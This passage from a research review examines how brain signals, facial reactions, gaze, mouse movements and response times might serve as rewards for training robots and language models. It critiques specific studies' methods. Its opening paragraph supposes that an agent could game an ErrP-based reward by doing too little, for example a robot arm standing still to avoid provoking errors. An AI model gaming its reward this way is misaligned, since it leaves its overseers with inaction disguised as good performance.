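Decoders also miss some kinds of mistake more often than others. In Xu and colleagues' maze, the decoder caught 77% of errors in which the agent moved to the wrong square and 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed where it was. Nine of the ten situations with the highest accuracy involved a wrong move. The difference is small, but a reward based on ErrPs could favour an agent that does too little over one that makes visible mistakes. For example, a robot arm that stands still may receive a small reward at every step because it provokes no ErrP.

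### Surprise and disapproval

An ErrP doesn't necessarily mean that the viewer disliked what happened. Fava, Villani and Sabattini, in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, describe it as a response to an "unexpected action". People usually expect machines to act correctly, so unexpected actions are often bad, but the two can come apart:

| What the robot does | Good or bad? | Likely response, if the ErrP follows expectation |
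|---|---|---|
| Drops a cup it normally carries safely | Bad | Strong |
| Takes a new route that turns out to be safer | Good | Strong |
| Scrapes the same door frame it scrapes every day | Bad | Weak |
| Takes its usual safe route | Good | Weak |

A reward based on this response would penalise the new route but not the daily scrape. It could also change as people got used to the robot's repeated mistakes, even if its behaviour stayed the same. The P3 response to surprise overlaps in time with the ErrP's positive peak, which makes the two harder to separate.

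The experiments so far can't show how serious this problem is, because the actions labelled as mistakes also departed from a clear instruction or goal. Vukelić and colleagues displayed a green arrow along the shortest path and counted any movement in another direction as wrong. A decoder that detected only a mismatch with the arrow would have looked just as accurate as one that detected disapproval. Ehrlich and Cheng included blocks in which 50% of the turns were wrong, which makes rarity a less likely explanation for their results, but the wrong turns still conflicted with the key the person had just pressed.

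*EgoOddball* (2026), which concerns robots that monitor themselves for failure, similarly distinguishes between rare events, violated expectations, task errors and future failures. Its robot experiments provide no evidence about the brain, but the same distinction could guide a better ErrP test. People could watch a robot make unexpected mistakes and improvements, then rate each one. If the decoder responded equally to both, it would be measuring surprise.

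### Reactions on the face

A camera is cheaper than an EEG cap, needs no electrodes and can record people while they do something else. Cui and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed people watching an agent perform a task imperfectly, then trained a neural network to connect their facial reactions with known facts about the task, such as the reward for each event. The network could infer from recorded faces which events were better than others, and it used live reactions to improve the agent's behaviour. The team also applied it to a different task, judging a robot arm's movements.

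In the live test, unlike in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people reacted to the same agent that learned from them. But the calibration labels still came from rewards the researchers had set, not from people's opinions of the agent.

Faces can show pleasure as well as displeasure, whereas an ErrP signals only that something seems wrong. This makes it easier to tell approval from no reaction, though a blank face is as ambiguous as a missing ErrP. A smile may mean that the robot did well or that its failure was funny. People can also hide or exaggerate their expressions, which is harder to do with an ErrP because it begins within a fraction of a second.

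More recent work has moved out of the laboratory. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) examines people's reactions to robot errors "in the wild", and builds on studies that detect errors from people's gaze and their head and shoulder movements. Detecting an error is easier than producing a reward, because a robot that sees a puzzled look can stop and ask what went wrong without estimating how bad it was. In everyday settings, people also react to many things other than the robot, such as a friend's joke or a message on their phone.

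None of these reward experiments recorded faces and EEG at the same time, so they can't show which detects the same mistake more accurately. The two might work better together, since a camera can record whether someone was looking at the robot when the EEG showed no response.

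## Brain responses to danger and to an agent's performance

An error response comes after the mistake, which is too late if the mistake is a crash. Zhuang and colleagues instead recorded reactions to danger, when the car ahead braked suddenly. They measured the P3, the EEG response to surprising or task-relevant events, and trained a simulated car to avoid scenes likely to evoke a large P3. Researchers at Tufts University have used a slower signal, blood flow at the front of the brain, to estimate how well an agent is performing. Both groups report that their signal helped an agent learn, but they could have obtained much of the same information without recording brain activity.

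### From a braking car to a penalty

Participants in Zhuang and colleagues' study drove in virtual reality, using a steering wheel and pedals and wearing a 64-electrode EEG cap. They followed a car travelling at up to 8 metres per second, with another car close behind them, and tried to arrive as fast as possible without a collision. The car ahead braked at random intervals of 4 to 7 seconds. Each person drove one session by day and one by night. In two control sessions, an AI system handled the accelerator and brake while the person only steered. The team recruited 32 people and excluded 12 because of motion sickness or too little engagement with the driving, which left data from 20.

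The brain response peaked about 392 milliseconds after the car ahead began to brake, and it was larger when people had to brake than when the AI system braked for them. The peak tended to come later when braking was slower, although this result only just reached significance (p = 0.044).

The team's network predicted whether a response would be "high" (above 1.7 microvolts) from three-frame sequences of the road scene, in which each pixel showed only the type of object it belonged to. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the study's supplement, a version given only one frame was right 80% of the time, so the position of objects in the scene mattered much more than their movement.

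The car's reward at each step combined this prediction with several hand-written rules:

reward = time-gap reward − predicted chance of a high response − 100 for a collision − 1 for being almost stationary

The time gap is the distance to the car ahead divided by the car's own speed. A gap of 1 to 2 seconds earns a reward equal to the gap. The penalty for a shorter gap is 1 divided by the gap, and the penalty for a longer one is the gap itself, both capped at 10. Before any weighting, a gap of 2 seconds therefore adds 2 points and a gap of half a second subtracts 2. The predicted brain response can change the reward by at most 1 point per step. If people react more strongly when the car ahead is close, the predicted response also discourages tailgating, as the penalty for short gaps already does.

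### How well the car drove

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 for each collision. The team trained each method five times from different random starting points and tested it in a town not used in training.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Starting from a copy of human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
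| Human driving added to the agent's practice | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
| Collisions treated as a safety constraint | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| Reward model from ranked clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted P3 | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The predicted P3 had the highest average on both tasks, but its lead over ranked clips could easily be chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, the lead is 13 points with a standard error of about 22 for braking, and 8 points with a standard error of about 13 for the left turn. Its lead over reinforcement learning alone is nearly four standard errors for braking but only about 1.2 for the left turn.

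At least one of the reported spreads is also suspect. The paper gives the P3 method's route completion on the braking task as 85 ± 43, but five percentages that average 85 can't have a standard deviation above 34. The figure may be a misprint or a different measure of spread, so these standard errors are only a rough guide.

The left-turn result is also harder to interpret because the team timed brain responses from the moment the car ahead braked, and the left-turn task has oncoming cars instead of a car to follow. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor is specific to a scenario. The study therefore doesn't show that a car can learn to handle one kind of danger from reactions recorded in another.

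### What makes a P3 large

Zhuang and colleagues say the penalty for a large predicted P3 applies to scenes with higher "cognitive load or perceived difficulty", but research on the P3 only partly supports this description.

The review *Updating P300* (Polich, 2007) distinguishes two components of the P3. The P3a is strongest towards the front of the head and occurs when something striking captures attention. The P3b is strongest further back and occurs when a person identifies an event that matters to the task. According to the leading theory, the P3b accompanies an update to the person's picture of the situation. Rare events produce a larger P3 than common ones, and active tasks usually produce a larger one than passive watching. This fits the difference between Zhuang and colleagues' main and control sessions.

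Difficulty often has the opposite effect. Rosburg and Schmidt (2018), in *Potential Mechanisms for the Ketamine-Induced Reduction of P3b Amplitudes*, list experiments that made a target harder to distinguish from other stimuli. The P3b became smaller in all but one of those that measured it, while the P3a evoked by distracting stimuli usually became larger. *Event-related potential alterations in fragile X syndrome* notes that the P3b grows with effort and shrinks with difficulty, which makes it hard to interpret. A driver might therefore have a large P3b when an obvious hazard appears on a clear road, and a smaller one when trying to make out a pedestrian in heavy rain. A car trained to avoid large responses would then learn to be more cautious in the first situation than in the second, when it should do the reverse.

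The response in the driving study was strongest over the front and centre of the head, whereas Polich describes the standard P3 as getting stronger towards the back. This suggests that the P3a contributed a lot to the response. If so, the signal may reflect how suddenly something caught the driver's attention more than how difficult the situation was.

Timing could have affected the labels too. Polich reports that events close together produce smaller responses, and that intervals of 6 to 8 seconds or more remove the effect of an event's rarity. The car ahead braked 4 to 7 seconds after the previous braking, so some "low" responses may have been small because the interval was short rather than because the danger was mild.

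Preparing to move may also explain some of the difference in brain response between Zhuang and colleagues' main and control sessions, because participants pressed the brake only in the main sessions. They measured the response at the top of the head, where they say researchers often study the preparation of movement. *Applications of brain imaging methods in driving behaviour research* (2020) describes studies that predicted emergency braking from EEG before the driver reacted, and links part of the EEG activity to a brain area that prepares foot movements.

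*Passenger hazard perception based on EEG signals for highly automated driving vehicles* (2024) found a P3 brain response in passengers when another car cut in or a pedestrian crossed the road, but none when the car in front stayed in its lane. The passengers reacted noticeably later to sudden braking by the car in front than to other hazards. Measuring responses in a fixed time window could therefore underrate some dangers.

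### Surprise can be good or bad

Like an error response, even a clean P3 may not show whether an event was good or bad. Researchers have studied this with games in which people win or lose money. *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning*, a review, describes some experiments in which the P3 depended on the size of the outcome but not on whether it was a gain or a loss. Most of the experiments that did find a difference reported a larger P3 for gains, while others reported a larger P3 for losses. *Event-Related Potentials in Relation to Risk-Taking*, a systematic review, also found that most studies reported a larger P3 for gains. But in a recent learning experiment, *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, the P3 was larger for losses.

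Surprise has a more consistent effect. *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* found that activity in both the P3a and P3b time windows increased with how surprising an event was to the participant. In the driving task, nearly every surprise was a hazard, so a penalty for surprise worked as a penalty for danger. On an ordinary road, a driver might also have a large response to a traffic light turning green early or a friend waving from the pavement.

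### The missing hazard detector

The driving experiment would be stronger evidence for brain signals if the predicted P3 had worked better than a simple measure of danger. The simulator already provides one such measure, time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the difference in speed. For example, an agent 10 metres behind a car and approaching it at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The developers could subtract up to 1 point from the reward as this time falls, without recording anyone's EEG.

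Zhuang and colleagues trained the part of the agent that controls the car to predict time to collision as a side task, but none of the five rival methods used time to collision as a penalty. The closest method treated collisions as a safety constraint and responded only to actual crashes. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a human reaction from the benefit of any frequent, graded warning of danger. A version trained on shuffled brain labels would also help show how much of the improvement came from simply adding another term to the reward.

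This comparison matters more because the network succeeded in predicting the response. If distance and speed explain most of what it learned, measuring them directly would be cheaper than recording EEG. Nobody has a good formula for comparing dangers as different as a child near the kerb and a lorry drifting out of its lane. Brain responses would be more useful if they could put such dangers on one scale, but two driving tasks with a separate predictor for each can't test whether they do.

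### Testing on the same people

The 82% accuracy may also be inflated. Zhuang and colleagues divided their trials into five groups at random, so trials from one driver could appear in both the training and the test data. Suppose one driver always follows closely and has large brain responses, while another always keeps a long distance and has small ones. A network that learned to predict larger responses at shorter distances would be right about both drivers, even if distance had no effect on either driver's brain. Testing the network on drivers left out of training would be a better check.

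Many EEG studies have this weakness. Of 63 studies that used deep learning to identify clinical disorders, *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* found that only 17 clearly tested their models on new people. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* cites a marked fall in performance on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder data when researchers split the data by person instead of by recording. Those models received EEG as input and could recognise a person's brain activity directly. The driving network received only road scenes, so it may have benefited less from the overlap.

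### Hours of driving and hours of ranking

Zhuang and colleagues present EEG as a way to reduce the labour of ranking outputs, and they also tested a ranking method, which allows a rare comparison of the two. For the ranking method, three people took about 10 hours to make 2,000 comparisons of 2-second driving clips. If 2,000 is the total for all three, each comparison took about 18 seconds. Christiano and colleagues' contractors, who took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison of similar clips, would have finished in about two to three hours.

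The 20 people whose data the team kept each completed four braking sessions of roughly 6 minutes, which took about 8 hours in total. If the 12 excluded people also completed every session, the total would be nearly 13 hours. Fitting the 64-electrode caps, at a modest half hour per person, would add another 16 hours for all 32 people, plus the time of whoever fitted them. The sessions for the left-turn task would add more.

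The number of labels was probably similar too. Braking events came every 5.5 seconds on average, so a 6-minute session contained at most about 65. The 20 drivers' braking sessions would together contain about 5,200 events, half of them in control sessions, before the team discarded trials in which drivers weren't looking at the car ahead.

This study therefore provides no evidence that EEG is cheaper. The EEG sessions did have one practical advantage because they also recorded how people drove. Copying human driving scored 55 on the braking task without any brain data.

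### The same kind of response as a reward

In another driving project, *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017) gave this kind of response the opposite meaning. They treated it as a sign of interest, and trained a simulated car to slow down near things its passenger wanted to see. Their decoder labelled objects using EEG (including the P3), pupil size and how long the passenger looked at each one. Software then compared the objects' appearance, corrected labels that didn't fit those of similar-looking objects, and extended the labels to objects the passenger had never seen.

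The car earned 1 point at each step for staying between 5 and 60 metres behind another car, and lost 10 if it left that range. It also earned 3 points near an object labelled interesting and lost 1 near any other object. The gain was larger than the loss because only a quarter of the objects were targets. On average, the trained cars kept targets in view about 20% longer than other objects.

The method worked for 8 of 10 people. For the other two, the system labelled almost everything as interesting, including 95% and 99% of the objects that weren't targets. In the worse case, the car earned an average of 3 points near a target and 2.96 near anything else, so the reward for slowing down was almost the same near any object. When the team simulated a person with random labels as a check, the car treated all objects much the same.

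But the recordings came from an earlier study in which researchers told people to count objects from an assigned category, such as grand pianos. The decoder therefore learned to recognise "interest" only in the sense that an object mattered to the counting task, whether or not the person liked it. During the car's training, software took each object's true category and added errors at the rate measured for that person, so the agent learned from a noisy version of information the researchers already had, as in Kim and colleagues' robot experiments.

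The P3 component doesn't indicate whether a car should seek out an event or avoid it. Zhuang and colleagues gave predicted responses a weight of −1, while Shih and colleagues gave objects labelled as interesting a reward of 3. Both choices made sense because almost everything that evoked a large response was a hazard in Zhuang's experiment and a target in Shih's. If a cyclist fell in front of the car, the passenger would probably have a strong response, and a system that treated it as interest would be rewarded for lingering.

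### Watching an agent through blood flow

The Tufts researchers used fNIRS for their slower signal. Santaniello and colleagues recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 and placed a sensor headband over the front of the brain. Participants either watched or controlled an agent in three tasks: moving a cube to a marked spot with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft between two flags, and flying a bird through gaps between pipes. Each person completed three or four of the six combinations of task and role, spending 2 to 5 minutes on each.

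In the watching sessions, the agent performed well at the start of each attempt, then at some point switched to poor behaviour until the end. The robot arm might move smoothly to the wrong place, which counted as suboptimal, or jerk about and drop the cube, which counted as worst-case. The decoder's task was to classify performance either as good or bad, or as good, suboptimal or worst-case.

The team measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of mistakes the decoder catches:

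F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect decoder has an F1 of 1. In the earlier example of a decoder that is right 80% of the time when 10 of 100 actions are mistakes, recall is 0.8 and precision is 0.31, so F1 is only 0.44. An F1 score also needs a baseline for comparison. In Shih and colleagues' study, calling every object a target gives perfect recall and a precision of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40, almost exactly the score of their worst participant.

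Santaniello and colleagues' scores depended heavily on whether the decoder had been trained on data from the person it was tested on. The table's figures for new people are averages over the six combinations of task and role.

| Data used to train the decoder | F1, two levels | F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person being tested | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A group that includes the person | 0.67 | 0.46 |
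| Only other people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Other people, then 20% of the new person's data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A decoder trained only on other people did no better than guessing. Fitting it to the new person improved it by a reported average of about 17% for two levels and 41% for three. These gains are relative to a very low starting point, so the two-level decoder was still only slightly better than chance. For now, each new user would need a calibration session, and the resulting decoder would be weak.

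The team balanced the classes before testing, so the 0.67 overstates how useful the method would be with a competent agent, which makes few mistakes. If 0.67 means catching 67% of mistakes and raising a false alarm on 33% of good actions, only 18% of alarms would be correct for an agent that makes a mistake in one action out of ten.

### A signal that arrives seconds late

The fNIRS signal is delayed by 5 to 7 seconds. A car moving at 8 metres per second would travel 40 to 56 metres in that time, so the signal comes too late to help the car avoid an immediate danger. The delay also makes it hard to identify which of several recent actions the person was reacting to.

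Santaniello and colleagues labelled each 5- to 7-second stretch of signal by the agent's performance at the end of that stretch. This method suits their experiment better than it would suit many real tasks. Once their agent began to fail, it kept failing until the attempt ended, so a late brain response would usually still get the right label. If a robot made a brief mistake and recovered, the response might arrive after the recovery and be labelled as good performance.

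The design could also have helped the decoder in ways unrelated to judgement. Bad performance always came after good performance, so a slow drift in the signal during each attempt could have helped to separate the two. The 7-second stretches of data started only 1 to 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring stretches could share up to 6 seconds. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) warns that related stretches from one recording can inflate test results when some are used for training and others for testing. If the Tufts team split the stretches at random, this may partly explain why scores were so much higher for people whose data had been used to train the decoder.

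### Where the signal enters the learning process

In July 2026, the Tufts group reported using these recordings to train a new simulated robot arm to pick up and place a cube (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*). The data came from 21 people who had watched or controlled the earlier arm. The new arm learned partly from its own practice and partly from the recorded movements, each labelled with the decoder's estimate of how good it was.

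The team tried adding this estimate to the reward for the movement, using it to decide which recorded movements to train on more often, and using it to adjust action values. An action value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a particular action in a particular situation. The agent chooses actions with high values, so changing them affects its behaviour more directly than changing one step's reward.

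Adjusting action values worked best, and combining all three methods also worked well. Changing which movements the arm trained on gave a modest improvement. Adding the signal to the reward made little or no difference. Each learning curve was an average of five runs. The signal helped most when the arm received the recordings at the start of training, and it did not help if the arm already succeeded in more than about 20% of attempts.

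This result matters for replacing human rankings because RLHF uses feedback as a reward. The driving and robot-arm studies that reported a benefit from brain signals also used them in the reward. The Tufts result suggests that a developer can't assume a decoded signal will help just because it is related to performance. It doesn't rule out brain signals as a reward, since the arm already had a reward for the task and an algorithm well suited to it.

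To check that the improvement came from the signal, the team replaced some of the decoder's outputs with wrong ones. Adjusting action values helped less as they added more errors, so the accuracy of the estimates mattered. But this doesn't show that the estimates had to come from a brain. The dataset already contained a label for every movement, which the team had used to train the decoder. The natural comparison would have been to give the arm those labels directly, and this would probably have worked at least as well because the labels have no decoding errors.

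Those labels measured the agent's performance, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that the labels "are not guaranteed to reflect the participant's true judgment". They assumed that participants' judgments of the agent would match those derived from a near-optimal policy. For future work, they propose collecting labels that capture users' preferences more directly, which would require asking at least some participants for their judgments.

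## Signals from people reading and judging AI output

Unlike the Tufts group, researchers who study people reading text or comparing images often ask for a verdict while they record brain activity, eye movements or response times. They can therefore test whether a signal could replace a comparison or add to it. A replacement has to reveal which output the person prefers, while an addition has to supply something the person's click leaves out, such as how strong the preference was. Replacement is harder, and usually its only benefit is that the person doesn't have to click.

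### EEG from people reading film reviews

Harada and Oseki tried to replace human preference comparisons. They used ZuCo, an existing dataset of EEG and eye movements recorded simultaneously while 12 people read about 400 sentences from film reviews. The eye-tracking data showed when a reader was looking at each word, so the team could match the word to the brain activity at that moment.

The readers read one sentence at a time and tried to work out whether it was positive, negative or neutral. They never compared two texts or said which they liked. Harada and Oseki built the pairs afterwards from sentiment labels that came with the sentences, always treating a positive sentence as "preferred" and a neutral or negative one as "rejected". The labels were therefore the same for every reader, even one who might have preferred a witty negative film review to a dull positive one.

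The decoder was a language model, Llama-3-8B, adapted to output a score. It received the words of each sentence as well as the EEG, and it learned to score the positive sentence in each pair higher. On sentences left out of its training, it picked the right one this often:

| Input to the decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

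Most of the accuracy came from the text, and adding EEG removed about a sixth of the remaining errors. The result with noise shows that the gain didn't come just from giving the model more numbers, but random noise is a weak control. The team divided the EEG according to where people were looking, so the recordings could also contain information about how long a reader spent on a word or whether they skipped it. EEG from a different sentence, or the eye movements alone, would have been a stricter test.

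Harada and Oseki then used the decoded pairs to train GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. They compared this with training on human feedback, using 506 pairs from the 47 sentences that people had also rated on a five-point scale. GPT-4o judged which trained model wrote more positive text. The model trained on EEG-decoded pairs did as well as the one trained on human ratings, or slightly better, which is the basis for the claim that EEG can match explicit feedback. However, a model trained on pairs from the text-only decoder did about as well, so the EEG may have contributed little.

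The trained model learned what the labels rewarded. When a prompt asked whether anyone needs a 77-minute film to make an obvious point, it answered "Absolutely!" and then praised the players of a great team. A system trained on this signal learns to be positive, which readers want only if they asked for praise.

### EEG from people comparing answers

The work on *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, released in 2026, came closer to real preference labelling. Researchers recorded EEG from 21 people as they judged pairs of answers from vision-language models, which respond to images as well as text. The recordings contained some information about which answer people preferred, and real EEG consistently did better than noise. But combining EEG with existing reward models did no better than using the reward models alone.

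These two findings are compatible. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 75% chance of being preferred, which is odds of 3 to 1, and an EEG decoder that is right 60% of the time picks B. If their errors are independent, the decoder's choice contributes odds of 1.5 to 1 for B, and the combined odds still favour A by 2 to 1. A decoder this weak can change the preferred answer only when the reward model's estimate is between 40% and 60%. A signal can therefore be real and still almost never change a label, so performing better than chance is much easier than improving on a prediction made from the text.

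### Steering an image generator

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) want to replace clicks with EEG signals as feedback for people who can't easily speak or move, such as those with motor neurone disease. Ten healthy young adults each viewed 130 AI-generated images with the prompts that produced them. They pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied with each image, then judged it again. The team discarded trials in which the two answers differed and trained a decoder on the rest.

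The decoder used two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, to exclude the brain activity that drives the finger. It distinguished satisfaction from dissatisfaction with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the electrodes at the front of the head lowered accuracy most, to 75.9%, while removing those over the areas that control movement lowered it least. This supports the interpretation that the decoder detected an evaluation rather than a movement. But discarding inconsistent answers also removed the cases in which people were least sure, which a system in daily use could not do. The team also located the two-second window by counting back from the button press, a marker that is missing when a user can't press a button.

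The team then used the decoder to control an image generator. If the estimated chance of satisfaction was below 50%, a multimodal language model looked at the image, criticised it and rewrote the prompt, and the generator tried again, up to five times. The EEG determined only whether to try again and contained no instruction about what to change. Five people judged the results.

| Image generator | Satisfactory at first attempt | After the EEG-controlled loop |
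|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58% | 95% |

These gains are large, but they come from comparing one attempt with as many as six. The team didn't test a version that rewrote every prompt without EEG, or one that decided at random whether to rewrite.

To estimate roughly how much the EEG could have contributed, suppose that rewriting had no effect, so each new GPT-4o image had the same 65% chance of being satisfactory, and that the decoder was right 80% of the time about both good and bad images. Choosing when to stop would then raise the success rate to about 88%, close to the reported 92%. The same calculation for Stable Diffusion XL gives only about 10%, far below the reported 28%, so rewriting must have caused much of the improvement there. The calculation overstates the EEG's contribution,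 since some prompts are hard and would fail repeatedly. With strong generators, a fairly accurate stop signal could be useful to someone who has no other way to give one, but a button would work better for anyone able to press it.

### What eye movements show about reading

A reader's eyes pause on a word, usually for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. The pauses are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades, and the reader takes in information during the fixations. An eye tracker uses them to calculate measures for each word, such as the length of the first fixation, the number of fixations and the total reading time. The first fixation on a word mostly reflects recognising it, while returning to the word suggests that the reader is resolving something about the sentence.

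None of these signals measures approval. People look longer at long or rare words regardless of what they think of the sentence. A reader may also return to a phrase because it is badly written, surprising, or exactly what they were looking for.

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use gaze for language models. Instead of recording readers, the team used other models to predict how a typical reader's eyes would move over each answer in existing datasets of human preferences. They gave a reward model these predictions along with the text and reported accuracy gains of over 10%. Because the predictions were calculated from the same text, they couldn't contain anything about the person who made the judgement. They could, however, make some features of the text easier for the reward model to use, based on how other people had read other sentences.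 The result is useful for building reward models, but it provides no evidence that a reader's gaze can replace their stated preference.

Much the same group then tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read two chatbot answers to a question, one after the other, and chose between them (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025, *OASST-ETC Dataset*). Readers spent longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. The difference in total reading time was 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.26 for answers on which the participants were unanimous. If the differences follow a bell curve, readers spent longer per word on the rejected answer in only about 58% to 60% of pairs.

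Even this may overstate the link to preference. The team took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the original dataset, so it compared its readers' eye movements with other people's judgments. The preferred answers were also much longer, and people may skim long answers. When the team replaced the recordings with model-generated gaze, the differences in total reading time shrank, and for the unanimous answers none of the three measures differed significantly. Predicted gaze is therefore a poor substitute for recorded gaze in the task for which the 2024 study used it.

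### Eye movements when choosing between images

Gaze is more informative when both options are on the screen at once. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, recorded 30 people making 1,800 choices between two AI-generated images. People took 11 seconds on average and divided their attention about evenly for most of that time. In the final second, their eyes moved towards the image they were about to choose, a pattern psychologists call the gaze cascade. In about 80% of choices, they were looking at that image when they pressed the key.

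The last image a person looked at matched their choice 76% of the time. Without that measure, the other measures, such as total looking time and number of returns, predicted the choice with 68% accuracy. People looked at the chosen image for only slightly longer in total, 2.30 seconds against 2.13.

Eye tracking is a poor replacement for the key press, because it recovers with 76% accuracy an answer that the key press would give exactly. The last fixation may also be part of answering, since people tend to look at what they have decided to pick.

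The more useful finding is that the number of times people switched between the two images helped predict their confidence, which the key press doesn't record. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high after each choice. The number of switches distinguished high confidence from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category. People switched 0.38 times per second when they had low confidence and 0.31 times when they had high confidence, so uncertain people didn't switch more only because they took longer. The advantage over response time is smaller on a measure that doesn't depend on where the cut-off falls. Given one high-confidence choice and one less confident choice, the number of switches identified the high-confidence one 70% of the time, compared with 66% for response time.

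A developer could use this to give less weight to uncertain choices. But confidence doesn't show how strong a preference is, because a person can be certain that an image is better with one small flaw removed and hardly care about the difference. It doesn't show that a judgment is accurate either, because a misleading answer can leave people confident.

### Webcams and mouse movements

Laboratory eye trackers are too expensive for ordinary labelling. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used the webcams and mice of 59 online workers, who asked chatbots about topics they chose themselves. For 695 questions, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. About ten times a second, software recorded the mouse's position and estimated where the worker was looking.

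The team trained a simple model to predict each choice from these recordings and the lengths of the texts. They then fine-tuned eight small language models on the predicted preferences, using a form of direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after fine-tuning.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting choices | Gain in answer score |
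|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' stated choices | (these were the target) | 0.11 |

Mouse movements were more useful than eye movements, largely because people have to put the pointer on a long answer to scroll through it. Workers were more likely to prefer an answer they had read to the end. Gaze mattered more for short answers, which need no scrolling.

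Two problems weaken the 64% result. The team chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices later used to test the model, which tends to inflate accuracy. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%. Some measurements also covered the time when workers were entering their ratings, so part of the signal could come from the act of answering. The gain over the text-only models is probably real, since those models were close to chance, but it may be nearer to 5 points than 9.

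A prediction that is right 64% of the time carries about 0.06 bits of information about the person's choice. Around 17 such predictions would carry as much information as one stated choice between evenly matched answers. The recordings could still be worth using if they come free from people who would never have answered a question.

Strangely, preferences predicted from mouse movements trained better models than the stated choices they were meant to predict. Chang and colleagues point to a difference in method. Each prediction had a confidence level, which training used to give clearer preferences more weight, while the stated choices were unweighted. If this explains the result, the benefit came from knowing which preferences were clear, and the fair comparison would be with stated choices weighted by mouse movements. The team didn't test this approach, which would use mouse movements to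 supplement stated choices instead of replacing them.

The AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is another weak point. In a check with 30 prompts and one of the eight models, people rated the answers 0.38 points higher after training on mouse and gaze, and 0.41 points lower after training on the text-only predictions. The judge had scored both kinds of training as equal gains. The people's ratings favour the implicit signals, but 30 prompts is very few, and the raters agreed only weakly.

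This reward model also needs a recording for every answer it scores. Unlike an ordinary reward model, or Zhuang and colleagues' network for road scenes, it can't score an answer that nobody has read. Developers would have to show people new answers in every round of training.

### Why a quick choice can mean a strong preference

Response time is easier to collect, since any labelling website can record it. Researchers usually interpret it with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person comparing A and B gathers evidence gradually. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option, but it fluctuates randomly because some of the evidence is misleading. The person chooses A if the total reaches +b and B if it reaches −b. The boundary b represents caution, and the drift v is the difference in value between the options.

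As Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note, ignoring the time turns this into the Bradley–Terry model, with a chance of choosing A of 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)). The average time follows from the same assumptions:

average time = b × tanh(bv) / v

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With b set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, the two formulas give:

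| Difference in value (v) | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The choices hardly change between the last two rows, but the average response time halves. Response times could therefore distinguish dangerous medical advice from a spelling mistake, if people reject the dangerous advice faster.

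In this model, people with a strong preference answer quickly whether they prefer A or B, so response time alone does not show which option they chose. It can therefore add to a comparison but not replace one.

### A laboratory test of size and direction

Xing measured how much information choices and response times each provide, using an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

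So response time supplied information that the choice lacked, but so little that it takes nearly 30 measurements to get one bit. People's times also overlap so much that one quick answer is weak evidence about a single pair.

The same recordings also tracked gaze. For a fixed difference between the bars, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a one-step improvement in the bar itself. If looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it, a layout that draws the eye to one answer will win it votes. But causation could run the other way, as in the gaze cascade, and Xing notes that we can't tell which from these data.

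### Averaging people who disagree

Response times could also help when labellers have different tastes. Suppose 60% of them prefer A with a difference in value of 2, and 40% prefer B with a difference of 4. A wins 59% of the votes, but the average difference in value favours B by 0.4. In the drift-diffusion model, people who choose B take about half as long as people who choose A, so the developer could detect that their preference is stronger.

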